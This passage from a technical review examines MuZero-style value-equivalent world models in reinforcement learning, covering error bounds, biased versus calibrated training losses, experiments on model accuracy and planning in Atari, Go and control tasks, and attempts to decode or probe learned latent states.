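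They tested this on the 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames per game, three runs of each version and no replay buffer. The modified version had a higher median score relative to humans. Its final score was higher in 32 games, lower in 21 and the same in 4, and a statistical test across games gave $p = 0.044$. Some changes were large. The score in *Seaquest* rose from about 27,500 to 141,700, while in *Robotank* it fell from 53 to 25.

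This gain is small and has weak statistical support, and the theory may not explain it. Extra prediction targets can help a network learn useful features whatever the targets are, and the experiment did not control for that. Grimm and colleagues also note that a store of old games, which MuZero normally has, may already provide some of the benefit.

Bratus's (2024) bachelor's thesis, *Generalisation Ability of Proper Value Equivalence Models in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives more direct evidence about how many policies a model needs. Bratus trained models on the same grid of 104 squares, either by maximum likelihood or on the exact values of a set of deterministic policies, and measured how accurately each model predicted the values of policies not used in training. The value-trained models did much worse than the maximum-likelihood ones with 4 to 16 training policies, but better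 with 32 to 256. So a few dozen policies out of $4 \times 10^{62}$ were enough to beat maximum likelihood on this grid, although an agent would not normally have their exact values.

### Models that are only nearly right

A trained model will never satisfy these equations exactly, and the 2021 theory offers no guarantee for one that only nearly satisfies them. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) replaces each equation with a tolerance. If a model's value for every policy is within $\delta$ of the true value, the policy with the highest value in the model is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best policy, because the model can underestimate the best policy by at most $\delta$ and overestimate another by at most $\delta$.

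They then work out how large $\delta$ can be when the agent has only estimates of the value functions. Suppose the estimates are within $\epsilon_v$ of the true values, and the model's $k$-step updates of them are within $\epsilon$ of the correct results, for every policy. The loss from planning with the model is then at most

$$\frac{2\,(\epsilon + 2\gamma^k \epsilon_v)}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_v = 0.1$, this is 3.8 for one-step updates and 0.24 for ten-step updates. Longer updates rely less on the estimated values, which is a reason to train a model over several steps, as MuZero does. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of longer updates, because accuracy to within 0.01 is usually harder to achieve over ten steps than over one.

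A more general version of the bound covers any set of functions. One term measures how badly the model fits those functions, and another measures the error in approximating the true value functions with weighted sums of them. Adding functions tends to reduce the second error, but a model with limited capacity will then fit each function less well. Grimm, Barreto and Singh tested this trade-off in Four Rooms with up to 19 random functions and transition tables of different ranks. Some of the most restricted models planned better when they had fewer functions to fit.

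Tolerances also help meet Hadamard's requirement that a slight change in the problem should not invalidate the solution. If every reward changes by at most 0.001, no policy's value changes by more than 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so a model that was within 0.05 of the true values is still within 0.06.

Tolerances don't make the model unique, though. Reward and a set of policies determine a class of models but give no basis for choosing among them. For the robot, the class shrinks to a single model only when the set includes enough policies that depend on the light, and that model is the full description of its world.

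## Does minimising the training loss yield a correct model?

Value equivalence defines which models are good enough for planning, but an agent learns its model by minimising a loss on recorded experience. Voelcker and colleagues show that with stochastic models, which assign probabilities to several next states, an incorrect model can minimise that loss, even with unlimited data and a network that could represent the correct one.

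### One loss with two settings

MuZero's value loss and Farahmand's 2018 method, known as IterVAML, are closely related. Voelcker and colleagues write both as one loss with two settings. The first, $m$, is the number of steps the model takes before the program checks the value it predicts. The second, $b$, is the number of real rewards in the target before an estimated value stands in for the rest:

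$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(V(\hat{x}_m) - \big(r_m + \gamma r_{m+1} + \dots + \gamma^{b-1} r_{m+b-1} + \gamma^b V_{\text{old}}(x_{m+b})\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the state the model reaches after $m$ steps, and $x_m$ is the state the environment reached after the same actions. $V_{\text{old}}$ is an older copy of the value function $V$. The program treats the whole target as fixed.

| Method | $m$ | $b$ | What the loss can train |
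|---|---|---|---|
| IterVAML | 1 or more | 0 | the model |
| MuZero | 1 or more | 1 or more | the model and the value function |
| Temporal-difference learning | 0 | 1 or more | the value function |

With $b = 0$, the target is the estimated value of the state that actually followed. With $m = 0$, the loss doesn't involve the model and becomes the standard loss for learning values without one. MuZero's full loss for Atari sums the terms from $m = 0$ to $m = 5$, with $b = 10$.

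### Why a correct random model can lose

For planning, the average value of the next state under the model should equal the true average. The agent can't measure the difference between the two averages directly, because it has only one next state for each recorded moment. It therefore minimises a substitute loss that it can compute from samples. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss calibrated if every function that minimises it also makes the two averages equal, as long as at least one of the available functions does so.

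Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal chance, and take $m = 1$ and $b = 0$. The loss is then the squared difference between the value of a state sampled from the model and the value of the actual next state. A correct model's sample matches the actual value half the time and differs by 10 the other half, so its expected loss is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 is off by 5 every time, so its loss is 25. Minimising the loss therefore selects the second model over the correct one, even though its prediction of the next state is always wrong.

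That model still has the right average value, so a planner could use it for one step. But suppose the model can't predict any state worth exactly 5, and the nearest it can predict is worth 4. Always predicting that state gives a loss of $(4^2 + 6^2)/2 = 26$, which is still far below 50, and now the predicted value is wrong too.

To see where the extra loss comes from, write each value as its average plus a deviation. The deviations average to zero, and the model's draw is independent of the environment's, so the cross terms vanish:

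$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat{x}) - V(x'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}V(\hat{x}) - \mathbb{E}V(x')\big)^2 + \text{Var}\,V(\hat{x}) + \text{Var}\,V(x')$$

The goal is to minimise the first term. The last term depends only on the environment. The middle term penalises the model for being random, even when the environment is random in the same way.

| Model | Error in the average, squared | Model's variance | Environment's variance | Loss |
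|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10, equal chance | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Always a state worth 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Always a state worth 4 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 26 |

The result can be worse if there are no states of intermediate value. Suppose the only possible next states are worth 0 and 10, and the better one really occurs 60% of the time. A model that gives it probability $q$ has an expected loss of $60 - 20q$. The loss is 48 for the correct model ($q = 0.6$) and reaches its minimum of 40 for a model that always predicts the better state ($q = 1$). Minimising the loss therefore produces the second model, and an agent planning with it would value this gamble at 10 and choose it over a sure 7, even though its true expected value is 6.

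### The correction, and why it doesn't repair the values

Drawing $k$ states from the model and averaging their values divides the variance penalty by $k$. In the 60% example, the $q$ that minimises the loss falls from 100% with one draw to 70% with two and about 63% with four. Voelcker and colleagues remove the penalty by estimating it from the same draws and subtracting it. They prove that the corrected loss is calibrated. In the first example, the expected corrected loss is 25 for the correct model. It is also 25 for the model that always predicts 5, and 26 for the model that always predicts 4.

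The correction needs at least two draws for each recorded moment, which are easy to get because they come from the model. A similar problem, known as double sampling, affects some methods that learn values without a model. It is harder to fix there because the agent needs two independent next states from the real environment and usually gets only one.

MuZero also uses its loss to train the value function, which causes a separate error even if the model is perfect. When the environment moves with equal probability to a bad state worth 0 or a good state worth 10, the state the model draws differs from the real outcome half the time. If the model draws the bad state and the environment moves to the good one, the loss pushes the bad state's value towards 10. The target averages 5 whichever state the model draws, so the loss is lowest when the value function assigns 5 to both states.

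Subtracting the variance removes the preference for equal values, but the corrected loss only requires the two values to average 5, so 0 and 10, 5 and 5, and 10 and 0 all satisfy it. An agent that can choose between the two states needs to know which is better. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary loss for the value function, with $m = 0$ so that the prediction and the target start from the same real state.

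This does not make the original MuZero's loss uncalibrated, because its model is deterministic, so the variance penalty is zero. A later version of MuZero does represent chance, but it uses the same form of loss.

### When a deterministic model is enough

A deterministic model can't describe a coin toss, but it may still predict the average value of the outcomes, as Oh and colleagues conjectured in 2017. Voelcker and colleagues prove this for one step, provided that the states form a connected and compact space (roughly, a bounded continuum without gaps) and that the transition probabilities, the encoder and the value function are all continuous. The average next value lies between the lowest and highest values of any state. Since the values change continuously, some state must have that average value, and the model can predict that state.

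The predicted state may have nothing in common with either real outcome except its value. The proof also assumes that the encoder gives different states different latent states, so it doesn't cover an abstraction that merges them. Self-prediction can keep the model from predicting the right value, because it trains a deterministic model to predict the average next latent state. The value of that average equals the average value only if the value function is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant.

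More serious problems appear after the first step. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) describes an agent that can either stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The best plan in the forest is to hug only teddy bears, which earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home.

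Suppose the agent has mostly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies. A model that predicts reward from only the starting state and the actions will learn that visiting the forest and hugging brings a reward close to 1. An agent that hugs whatever it meets would actually average 0.25. A planner that uses the model will choose the forest. The model has fitted its data correctly, but in those data the choice to hug depended on the bear, which is not one of the model's inputs. More data from the same policy would not change the prediction.

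Rezende and colleagues name MuZero as a notable example of this kind of model. Under MuZero's targets, the error would appear only when the search goes two steps deep. The value recorded after entering the forest averages 0.5, so a search that stops there correctly selects home. If the search also simulates hugging, the predicted reward is close to 1 and the search selects the forest. The deeper search gives a worse decision even though every prediction matches the average in the training data.

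One remedy is to collect data with actions that don't depend on what the agent sees, but the agent would then take far too long to reach interesting situations. Even perfect predictions for fixed action sequences would undervalue the forest, giving 0.25 for hugging and 0 for running, because they ignore the agent's chance to look before choosing. Rezende and colleagues instead give the model a variable through which the agent's observations affect its actions, such as the probabilities its policy gave to each action. The model then learns to predict this variable as well as the reward. It must track whatever the policy responds to, but can ignore the rest of the observation.

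### What the experiments found

Voelcker and colleagues first tested the losses on randomly generated decision processes with 50 states, each leading to 10 possible next states. They varied the transitions from almost deterministic to equally likely for all ten next states, and limited the rank of the model's transition matrix. They gave every method the true rewards and kept the policy fixed, so the only task was to estimate that policy's values. Each comparison covered 1,000 problems.

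The corrected loss with $b = 0$ reliably gave the lowest value error, except in nearly deterministic problems, where it had no advantage. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss, with $m = b = 1$, did badly even when the environment was deterministic. The bias depends on the randomness of the model, not of the environment, and the models began training with their probabilities spread widely. Suppose the environment always moves to a state worth 10, while the model divides its probability between that state and one worth 0. Training can reduce the uncorrected loss to zero by giving both states a value of 10, without correcting the model's probabilities.

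For continuous control, they used three tasks with a simulated human figure and four with a simulated dog, the hardest in a standard benchmark. They trained deterministic and stochastic latent models, both with an added self-prediction loss, and ran every task at least 20 times.

| | Human figure (3 tasks) | Dog (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the MuZero-style loss | clear improvement | little difference |
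| Correcting the loss with $b = 0$ | smaller effect | smaller effect |
| Best type of model | deterministic, with $b = 0$ | stochastic |

Stochastic models succeeded on the dog tasks, which is surprising because the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness in the model makes it harder for the learned values to exploit the model's errors. So the choice between the two kinds of model depends on more than whether the world is random. With $b = 0$, the correction made the model noticeably more random but hardly changed its error in predicting values. Voelcker and colleagues conjecture that the larger gain for the MuZero-style loss came mainly from correcting the value function. On the human figure, agents failed completely when they trained without self-prediction, so a value loss was not enough by itself. They also failed when they trained their models on self-prediction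 alone.

*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of this work, tested a MuZero-style agent and an IterVAML agent on a running human figure with random noise added to its actions. Both did worse as the noise grew. At the highest noise level, the MuZero-style agent did no better than one whose model learned only by self-prediction, while the IterVAML agent kept some advantage. The 2023 paper attributes the difference to the bias in MuZero's value learning. However, the 2025 analysis classes MuZero's loss as calibrated when the model is deterministic, even in a random environment. The 2023 agents followed a design with a deterministic model, so the bias may not have caused the MuZero-style agent's drop in performance.

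In their 2023 experiments, Voelcker and colleagues also found that the MuZero-style loss was more reliable than IterVAML when the networks were smaller. They think this is because the MuZero-style value targets contain real rewards, while their IterVAML agent learned its values from rewards predicted by the model. MuZero's target is biased, but it can still work better than an unbiased target that depends on a poor model.

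### A setting where learning from cost provably works

For one classic type of problem, researchers have proved that predicting costs leads to a good latent state. In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, the state $x$ is a vector that changes linearly, the controller sees only a noisy linear function of it, and the cost is quadratic:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t \qquad y_t = Cx_t + v_t \qquad c_t = x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$$

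Here $u$ is the control, $y$ is the observation, and $w$ and $v$ are Gaussian noise. If the matrices are known, the best controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter and then applies a linear rule to the estimate. The filter's estimate is a linear function of past observations and controls. The right latent state is therefore known up to a change of coordinates, so one can prove a bound on how far a learned latent state is from it.

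Part I of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* explains why the method must predict costs over several steps. Consider a cart with position $p$ and velocity $v$, where each step costs $p^2$. The current cost does not depend on the velocity. Without noise or control, the cost over two steps is $p^2 + (p+v)^2$, which depends on both position and velocity. The method fits the sum of several costs as a quadratic function of the recent history, then factors the result to get a matrix that turns a history into a latent state. For the cart, this latent state would be $(p,\ p+v)$ or a rotated or mirrored version, which gives the same costs and also contains everything the controller needs.

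The method must next learn how the latent state changes. Part I considers problems that last a fixed time, with matrices that may change from step to step, and learns the transitions directly by fitting the next latent state. Part II of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* considers problems that go on indefinitely, with matrices that stay the same. It compares the direct approach with a MuZero-style approach that learns the transitions by predicting later costs.

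| Version | How it learns the transitions | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Part I | fits the next latent state | nearly optimal control with enough data, but a much weaker bound for the first few steps |
| Part II, direct | fits the next latent state | extra cost per step shrinks as $1/T$ |
| Part II, MuZero-style | fits the costs from the next step onward, then aligns the coordinates | extra cost per step shrinks as $1/T$ |

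$T$ is the number of steps in a single recording made with random controls. In Part I, the first few steps are harder because the controls have not yet moved the state in every direction. With too little data, the learned controller may do worse in those steps than applying no control.

The alignment in the bottom row is necessary because costs don't determine the latent coordinates. The method learns one map from the current history to the current latent state, and another from the history and control to the next latent state. For the cart, the first might produce $(p,\ p+v)$ and the second a mirrored version. Each would predict its own costs perfectly, but the controller would go wrong if it treated their outputs as having the same coordinates. Part II fixes this by finding the linear transformation that best matches the predicted next latent states to the encodings of the real next histories.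 MuZero's loss doesn't include this comparison. Part II suggests that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting costs over several imagined steps, but proves its result only for the version with alignment.

The proofs simplify MuZero in other ways too. The data come from random controls, so the method has no search and no policy to predict. It also solves a series of regressions with known solutions, whereas MuZero trains three networks together by gradient descent and might not reach the minimum. The bounds are also very loose. In Part II, the bound on the extra cost grows with the 23rd power of the state's dimension, so doubling the dimension multiplies the bound by about eight million. Bounds for methods that predict observations have the same dependence on $T$ but a better dependence on the dimensions, because each observation is a vector and each cost is a single number.

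The proofs assume that the system is stable without control, that the controls can influence every part of the state, and that every part of the state eventually affects the cost. The last assumption is the most relevant to abstraction, and the robot's red and blue light would violate it. The theorems therefore show that cost can reveal a hidden state when every part of that state affects the cost, but they don't show that training on cost will discard irrelevant parts. The method probably would discard them, because a component that never affects the cost adds nothing to the fitted quadratic function, so the factoring step would leave it out. MuZero's networks have no equivalent of that step.

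### Before the first reward

In LQG control, every step has a cost to learn from. In many other tasks, an agent can act for a long time without receiving any reward. Suppose the robot has to find its charger in a large building and hasn't reached it yet, so every recorded reward is 0. If the value function is also 0 everywhere, each value target is 0, because it is the sum of ten rewards and a discounted value. A model that predicts zero everywhere then has no reward or value error, whatever its transitions are, so a model in which the robot never moves can fit the rewards and value targets as well as the true one.

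In terms of value equivalence, the only function in use is zero everywhere, which would leave all 24 transition numbers unconstrained even in the four-state version of the robot's world. The coarsest abstraction that fits these data merges every state into one, and it becomes useless as soon as the robot finds the charger.

The policy targets don't help much either. When all values are equal, the search distributes its visits mainly according to the policy prior, so the target largely repeats what the network already predicted. An untrained network starts with arbitrary differences in value, and the model may learn to predict those for a while. But with MuZero's Atari settings, a value estimate ten steps ahead is discounted to $0.997^{10} = 0.97$ of its size, so the differences shrink as training repeats.

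A good model could help the robot search the building, but the robot can't learn one from reward until it has found the charger. If reaching the charger takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four options each time, random moves succeed about once in a trillion attempts. MuZero's score of 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge* is consistent with this. Once a reward appears, it at first affects the value targets for only the ten steps before it.

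Calibration can't solve this problem because the loss is already at its true minimum. Every policy the robot has tried earned no reward, so the zero model's values are correct for all of them. The robot needs either a first reward or another training target, such as self-prediction. Voelcker and colleagues note that a model can learn meaningful transitions through self-prediction before its values are accurate.

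## What trained MuZero models get right and wrong

Grimm and colleagues proved that a perfect fit to a simplified version of MuZero's loss gives the right values for the policy that collected the data. Jinke He and colleagues trained MuZero agents to test how close their models come to this and how useful they are for finding better policies.

They used three environments without randomness. In Cart Pole the agent balances a pole on a cart, in Lunar Lander it fires engines to land a spacecraft, and in the Atari game *Breakout* it bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They trained 30 agents each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 for *Breakout*, although their table of settings lists only ten random seeds for *Breakout*. They saved copies of the networks throughout training. The Cart Pole and Lunar Lander networks were tiny, with latent states of 8 and 10 numbers, so a full-sized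 MuZero might make smaller errors.

### Errors in predicted value

He and colleagues started from a state that the agent had reached in its own play and chose a sequence of $H$ actions. They compared the rewards $r$ that the sequence earns in the environment with the rewards $\tilde r$ that the model predicts for it:

$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k \tilde r_{t+k}\right|$$

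Suppose the robot is far from its charger, switches place and then stays put twice. Its rewards are 0, 1 and 1, for a discounted total of $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$. A model in which the robot never reached the charger would predict 0, so its error would be 1.71.

To score a whole policy, they averaged the differences over the sequences it might produce, then took the absolute value. This makes the test lenient, because overestimates for some sequences can cancel underestimates for others.

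In another way the test is stricter than value equivalence, because it counts only rewards and stops after $H$ steps. If a model gives a reward of 9 immediately in state B, when the real reward is 10 one step later, its values are right but its prediction at a horizon of one step is wrong by 9. The test is still a fair one for MuZero, because MuZero's loss also trains its reward predictions. In the main tests, the longest horizon was the number of steps covered in training, which was 10 for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for *Breakout*.

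The errors were close to zero at short horizons and grew steadily with the horizon in all three environments. They also grew when each model evaluated the policy that was collecting its training data, so the models were not fully value equivalent even for that policy. The errors fell towards the end of training, possibly because the policies had stopped changing.

### Unfamiliar actions and better policies

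He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to play them. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became more predictable. None of these sequences was longer than those used in training, so looking too far ahead can't explain the extra error.

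The errors could have two causes. The model may have merged states that differ only in the results of rare actions, which MuZero's loss allows, or it may have had too few examples of those actions to learn from. A generative world model trained on the same games would also have few examples of those actions. He and colleagues did not train one and leave the comparison to future work.

The model can be wrong about better policies because they, too, are unfamiliar. This matters more than errors about bad actions, which might do little harm if the agent never wanted to take them. He et al. used the model from each stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. In *Breakout*, this pattern was weak over five steps, which may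 be too short a time for policies to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the pattern was clearer.

Early in training, the model can therefore misjudge the improvements that planning is meant to find, and searching deeper in the same model won't correct these errors. The agent has to try new actions in the environment and retrain the model on the results.

### Searching without the policy prior

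He and colleagues next measured how well the models supported planning. They ran the search with either the learned model or the true one, and with either the policy prior or a uniform prior that treats all actions as equally promising. Instead of using the value network, the search played random actions inside the model from the end of each path and added up the rewards, for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in *Breakout*.

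| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | *Breakout* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | works to some extent, but far worse than with the true model | fails completely | fails completely |
| Policy prior | beats the policy network alone, but by much less than with the true model | beats the policy network alone, but by much less than with the true model | doesn't beat the policy network alone |

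This is a harsh test because random play produces many of the unlikely action sequences that the learned model predicts worst, while the true model predicts every sequence correctly. MuZero's normal search uses the value network instead of random play, and with that search the same agents did substantially better than their policy networks alone throughout training. The benefit of search therefore seems to have depended on the value network, at least in *Breakout*.

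### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues had reported much better results for the learned model in Go. They trained MuZero with searches of 800 simulations, which took about 0.1 seconds per move, and then gave the trained program more time. It played as well as AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules, at up to 10 seconds per move, or about 80,000 simulations at the same speed. The model therefore remained useful in searches a hundred times larger than those used in training.

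The comparison is between two complete programs with separately trained networks, so a stronger policy or value network in MuZero could have hidden some errors in its model. But if the model had failed badly in deep searches, MuZero could hardly have kept up with the program using the true rules as the time per move increased.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Atari with 50 simulations per search. The average score across the 57 games rose slightly as simulations increased to about 100, then levelled off and fell a little. They suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy network without searching.

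In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained smaller networks on five games and found a similar split. More simulations improved play in 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row. They made no difference in *Pong*, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*, scores dropped once the search reached thousands of simulations.

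### Where planning helps

MuZero uses search to compute policy targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues turned these three uses on and off separately in eight tasks, with ten training runs for each. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100. In place of search, the agent looked only one step ahead to compute targets and followed its policy network to choose actions.

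| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training actions only | Both, but no search after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| *Hero* (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| *Ms. Pacman* (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a simplified version) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
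| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

An agent that used search in none of these ways had a median score of 46.7. Most of the benefit of planning therefore came during training, and the trained policy network usually performed almost as well without search. The exceptions were Acrobot and Go. Without search after training, the Go agent's win rate against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%.

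Deeper search during training helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and *Ms. Pacman*, and hurt in Minipacman. But even in Go and Sokoban, agents that looked only two steps ahead learned reasonably well. A model can therefore be useful for training even if its errors grow as it predicts further ahead, as they did in He and colleagues' tests.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained agents with larger searches in every task except Go. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number. They then replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which raised scores by a median of only about 2 points over the usual setting. The score in *Ms. Pacman* more than doubled, but the simulator also contained information that the agent couldn't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

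Jinke He and colleagues found a much larger advantage for the true model, but they had removed the value network, so their search relied more on the model. Hamrick and colleagues kept both the value network and the policy prior. Their agents were also fully trained on the same tasks, so a better model had less room to improve their play.

To study planning in new situations, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on mazes they had never seen. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Search with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but those agents still scored far below agents trained directly on the test mazes. An accurate model couldn't make up for policy and value networks that worked poorly in the new mazes.

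### Why MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model

He and colleagues propose that the policy prior keeps the search where the model is accurate. The prior favours actions that the agent often takes, and the model has the most data about those actions. They tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps and found smaller value errors along the searched paths with the policy prior than with a uniform one.

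Their planning tests support the same explanation. A good prior speeds up the search even with a perfect model. But in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true one, and extra simulations made up the loss only slowly. This suggests that the prior also protects the search from the model's errors. The larger loss with the learned model didn't appear in *Breakout*.

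Hamrick and colleagues found that the prior also protects the search from errors in the value network. They replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used the true simulator. In Sokoban, five steps of this search try each of the five actions once, and choosing the action with the highest estimated value then did much worse than following the policy network. Since the simulator's predictions were correct, the errors came from the value network, which seems to be less accurate in states that the agent rarely reaches.

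This protection keeps the search close to familiar actions, which makes it less likely to discover a much better policy that begins with unfamiliar ones. The agent therefore has to improve in smaller steps.

Another explanation, from Guei and colleagues, is that errors cancel when the search averages many values. They compared the values of latent states produced by the dynamics function with those of latent states encoded from the real observations at the same moments. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 successive steps greatly reduced the difference, because the model overestimated some values and underestimated others. The results in Gomoku were similar. In *Pong*, averaging made no difference, because the errors tended to be in the same direction.

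Averaging can explain only part of MuZero's success. If 16 independent errors have a typical size of 0.4, their average has a typical size of 0.1, but an error that all 16 values share does not shrink. Guei and colleagues' argument that the search still converges on the best action assumes that the errors average out to zero. A shared error is harmless if it affects every action equally, but not in cases like Rezende and colleagues' forest, where the model consistently overvalues one choice. The comparison also measured errors against the value network's own estimates, so it couldn't reveal mistakes in those estimates.

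He and colleagues also speculate that the model matters more for representing values and policies than for planning. Training a network to predict several steps ahead may give it better latent states, and so better estimates of value and policy, even if the search adds little. MuZero's policy network plays Atari well without search, which fits this account. An experiment by Schrittwieser and colleagues also fits. They trained a network of the same size on *Ms. Pacman* with Q-learning and no search, and it learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score. But the change removed both the multi-step predictions and the search-based targets, and they attribute MuZero's advantage to the targets.

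The Sokoban scores count against the idea that better representation is enough. The agents that used search only to choose their training actions learned to predict five steps ahead, yet they scored 0. Adding deep search to compute the targets raised the score to 88.1. In Go, search was still valuable after training. A more direct test would be to train a network on the five-step loss and never use search. Hamrick and colleagues' agent with a score of 46.7 comes close, but it learned to predict only one step ahead, so its score doesn't separate the effect of search from the effect of the five-step loss.

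The explanations are compatible, and their importance probably depends on the task. Representation could explain much of the performance in many Atari games, but it can't explain why longer searches keep improving play in Go.

### Reading the latent states

Value errors measure how well a model predicts, but not what its latent states contain. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined the latent states of agents trained on MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The true state has two numbers, the car's position and velocity. The latent state had four, which the researchers projected into three dimensions to plot.

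At the start of training, all states occupied almost the same small region. They gradually spread into a curved sheet that still showed most of the original grid of positions and velocities, although some parts were stretched or compressed. States with low values lay at one end and states with high values at the other. Some states at opposite ends had been neighbours on the original grid, but the car would have needed many moves to get from one to the other. De Vries and colleagues conclude that MuZero recovered essential parts of the dynamics from reward alone.

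This is weaker evidence about abstraction than it may seem, because the encoder received the position and velocity directly and only had to preserve them. Both also matter for reaching the goal, so the task had no irrelevant detail like the robot's red and blue light for the model to discard.

De Vries and colleagues' more surprising finding was that the representation and dynamics functions placed the same run in completely different regions of the latent space. They plotted a successful run twice, once by encoding every real observation with the representation function, and once by encoding only the initial observation and letting the dynamics function produce the rest. The two paths should have matched, but the mismatch recurred across experiments, and MuZero's loss permits it.

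A model's predictions can still be useful when its predicted latent states follow a different path from the encoded ones. De Vries and colleagues gave their MountainCar agents a real observation only once every few steps, so the agents had to rely on the model in between. All the agents still solved the task with an observation every 10 steps, although training had unrolled their models for only three. With longer gaps, performance began to deteriorate. One agent kept succeeding for up to 200 steps, but its training included an extra loss that pulled the predicted latent states towards the encoded ones. The test used a single run of each version.

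Guei and colleagues trained a decoder, a network that reconstructs the observation from the latent state, together with the agent. In board games, the decoded positions were accurate for situations like those in recent training games. In Atari, the outlines were mostly right, but the ball was missing in *Breakout* and the ghosts were blurred in *Ms. Pacman*. In every game, the decoder reconstructed unusual positions from early in training less accurately.

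The pictures also got worse as the dynamics function ran further ahead. Go and Gomoku positions stayed clear for a few steps and had blurred by step 20. Even so, when the model ran from the start of a game, its decoded positions broadly followed the real ones. In Atari, the decoded images followed the real ones over five steps, the length used in training, but not over a whole game, and small moving objects were decoded least accurately.

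A decoded picture, good or bad, can't settle what an ordinary MuZero model represents. The decoder's loss also trained the encoder and the dynamics function, so it could have put details into the latent state that reward alone would have left out. In *Breakout*, the pictures were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a weight of 15 or less, and much better at 25. This may mean that the loss supplied the missing detail, although a low weight also slows the decoder's own learning. A decoder can also leave out the ball with little penalty because it covers only a few pixels, yet an agent that scored about 359 points in *Breakout* must have been responding to the ball somehow.

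A cleaner method is to freeze the trained model and then train a probe, a small model that predicts one quantity from the internal state. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) did this for two generative world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on *Breakout* and *Pong*. Linear probes could predict the positions of objects and the score, and more complex probes did only slightly better. When Zhang shifted the internal states along the directions that the probes had found, the models' predictions changed to match, which suggests that the models use this information.

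IRIS and DIAMOND learn to predict the screen, so the same probes would be more informative on a MuZero model trained without a decoder. For example, the probes could show whether the model encodes the score displayed in *Breakout*, which doesn't affect how the ball or paddle moves.

### Inspecting an agent's plans

Some of a MuZero plan is readable without a decoder, since the search tree stores actions, visit counts, rewards and values. In a board game, anyone who knows the rules can replay the moves on a real board. The tree doesn't directly show the situation the model predicts at each node.

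Guei and colleagues decoded a search tree from Gomoku and placed the true board beside the decoded one at every node. The decoded boards were accurate for legal positions but blurred when the search placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after the game ended. Someone inspecting the model can therefore treat a blurred board as a sign that the search has reached states unlike those the model was trained on.

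The model's value prediction can be correct even when the decoded board is blurred. When Guei and colleagues ran the model past the end of finished games, its predictions of the winner stayed accurate for about ten more steps. The value network and the decoder are separate and may rely on different parts of the latent state, so a clear board doesn't guarantee a correct value.

De Vries and colleagues found that the dynamics function can place latent states in a different region from encoded observations, so a decoder trained only on encoded observations may decode the states in a search tree incorrectly. Guei and colleagues partly avoided this by also training their decoder on latent states up to five steps ahead. But in Go and Gomoku, a search of 400 simulations reached an average depth of about 15, so much of the tree was deeper than the five steps covered in the decoder's training.

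Decoding is also least reliable where people most need it to check a plan. A person can check a Gomoku plan by replaying the moves, but many real environments have no simulator for doing this. The decoded picture might then be the only way to see what the model predicts. In the Atari games, that picture often lost the moving objects on which the plan depended.

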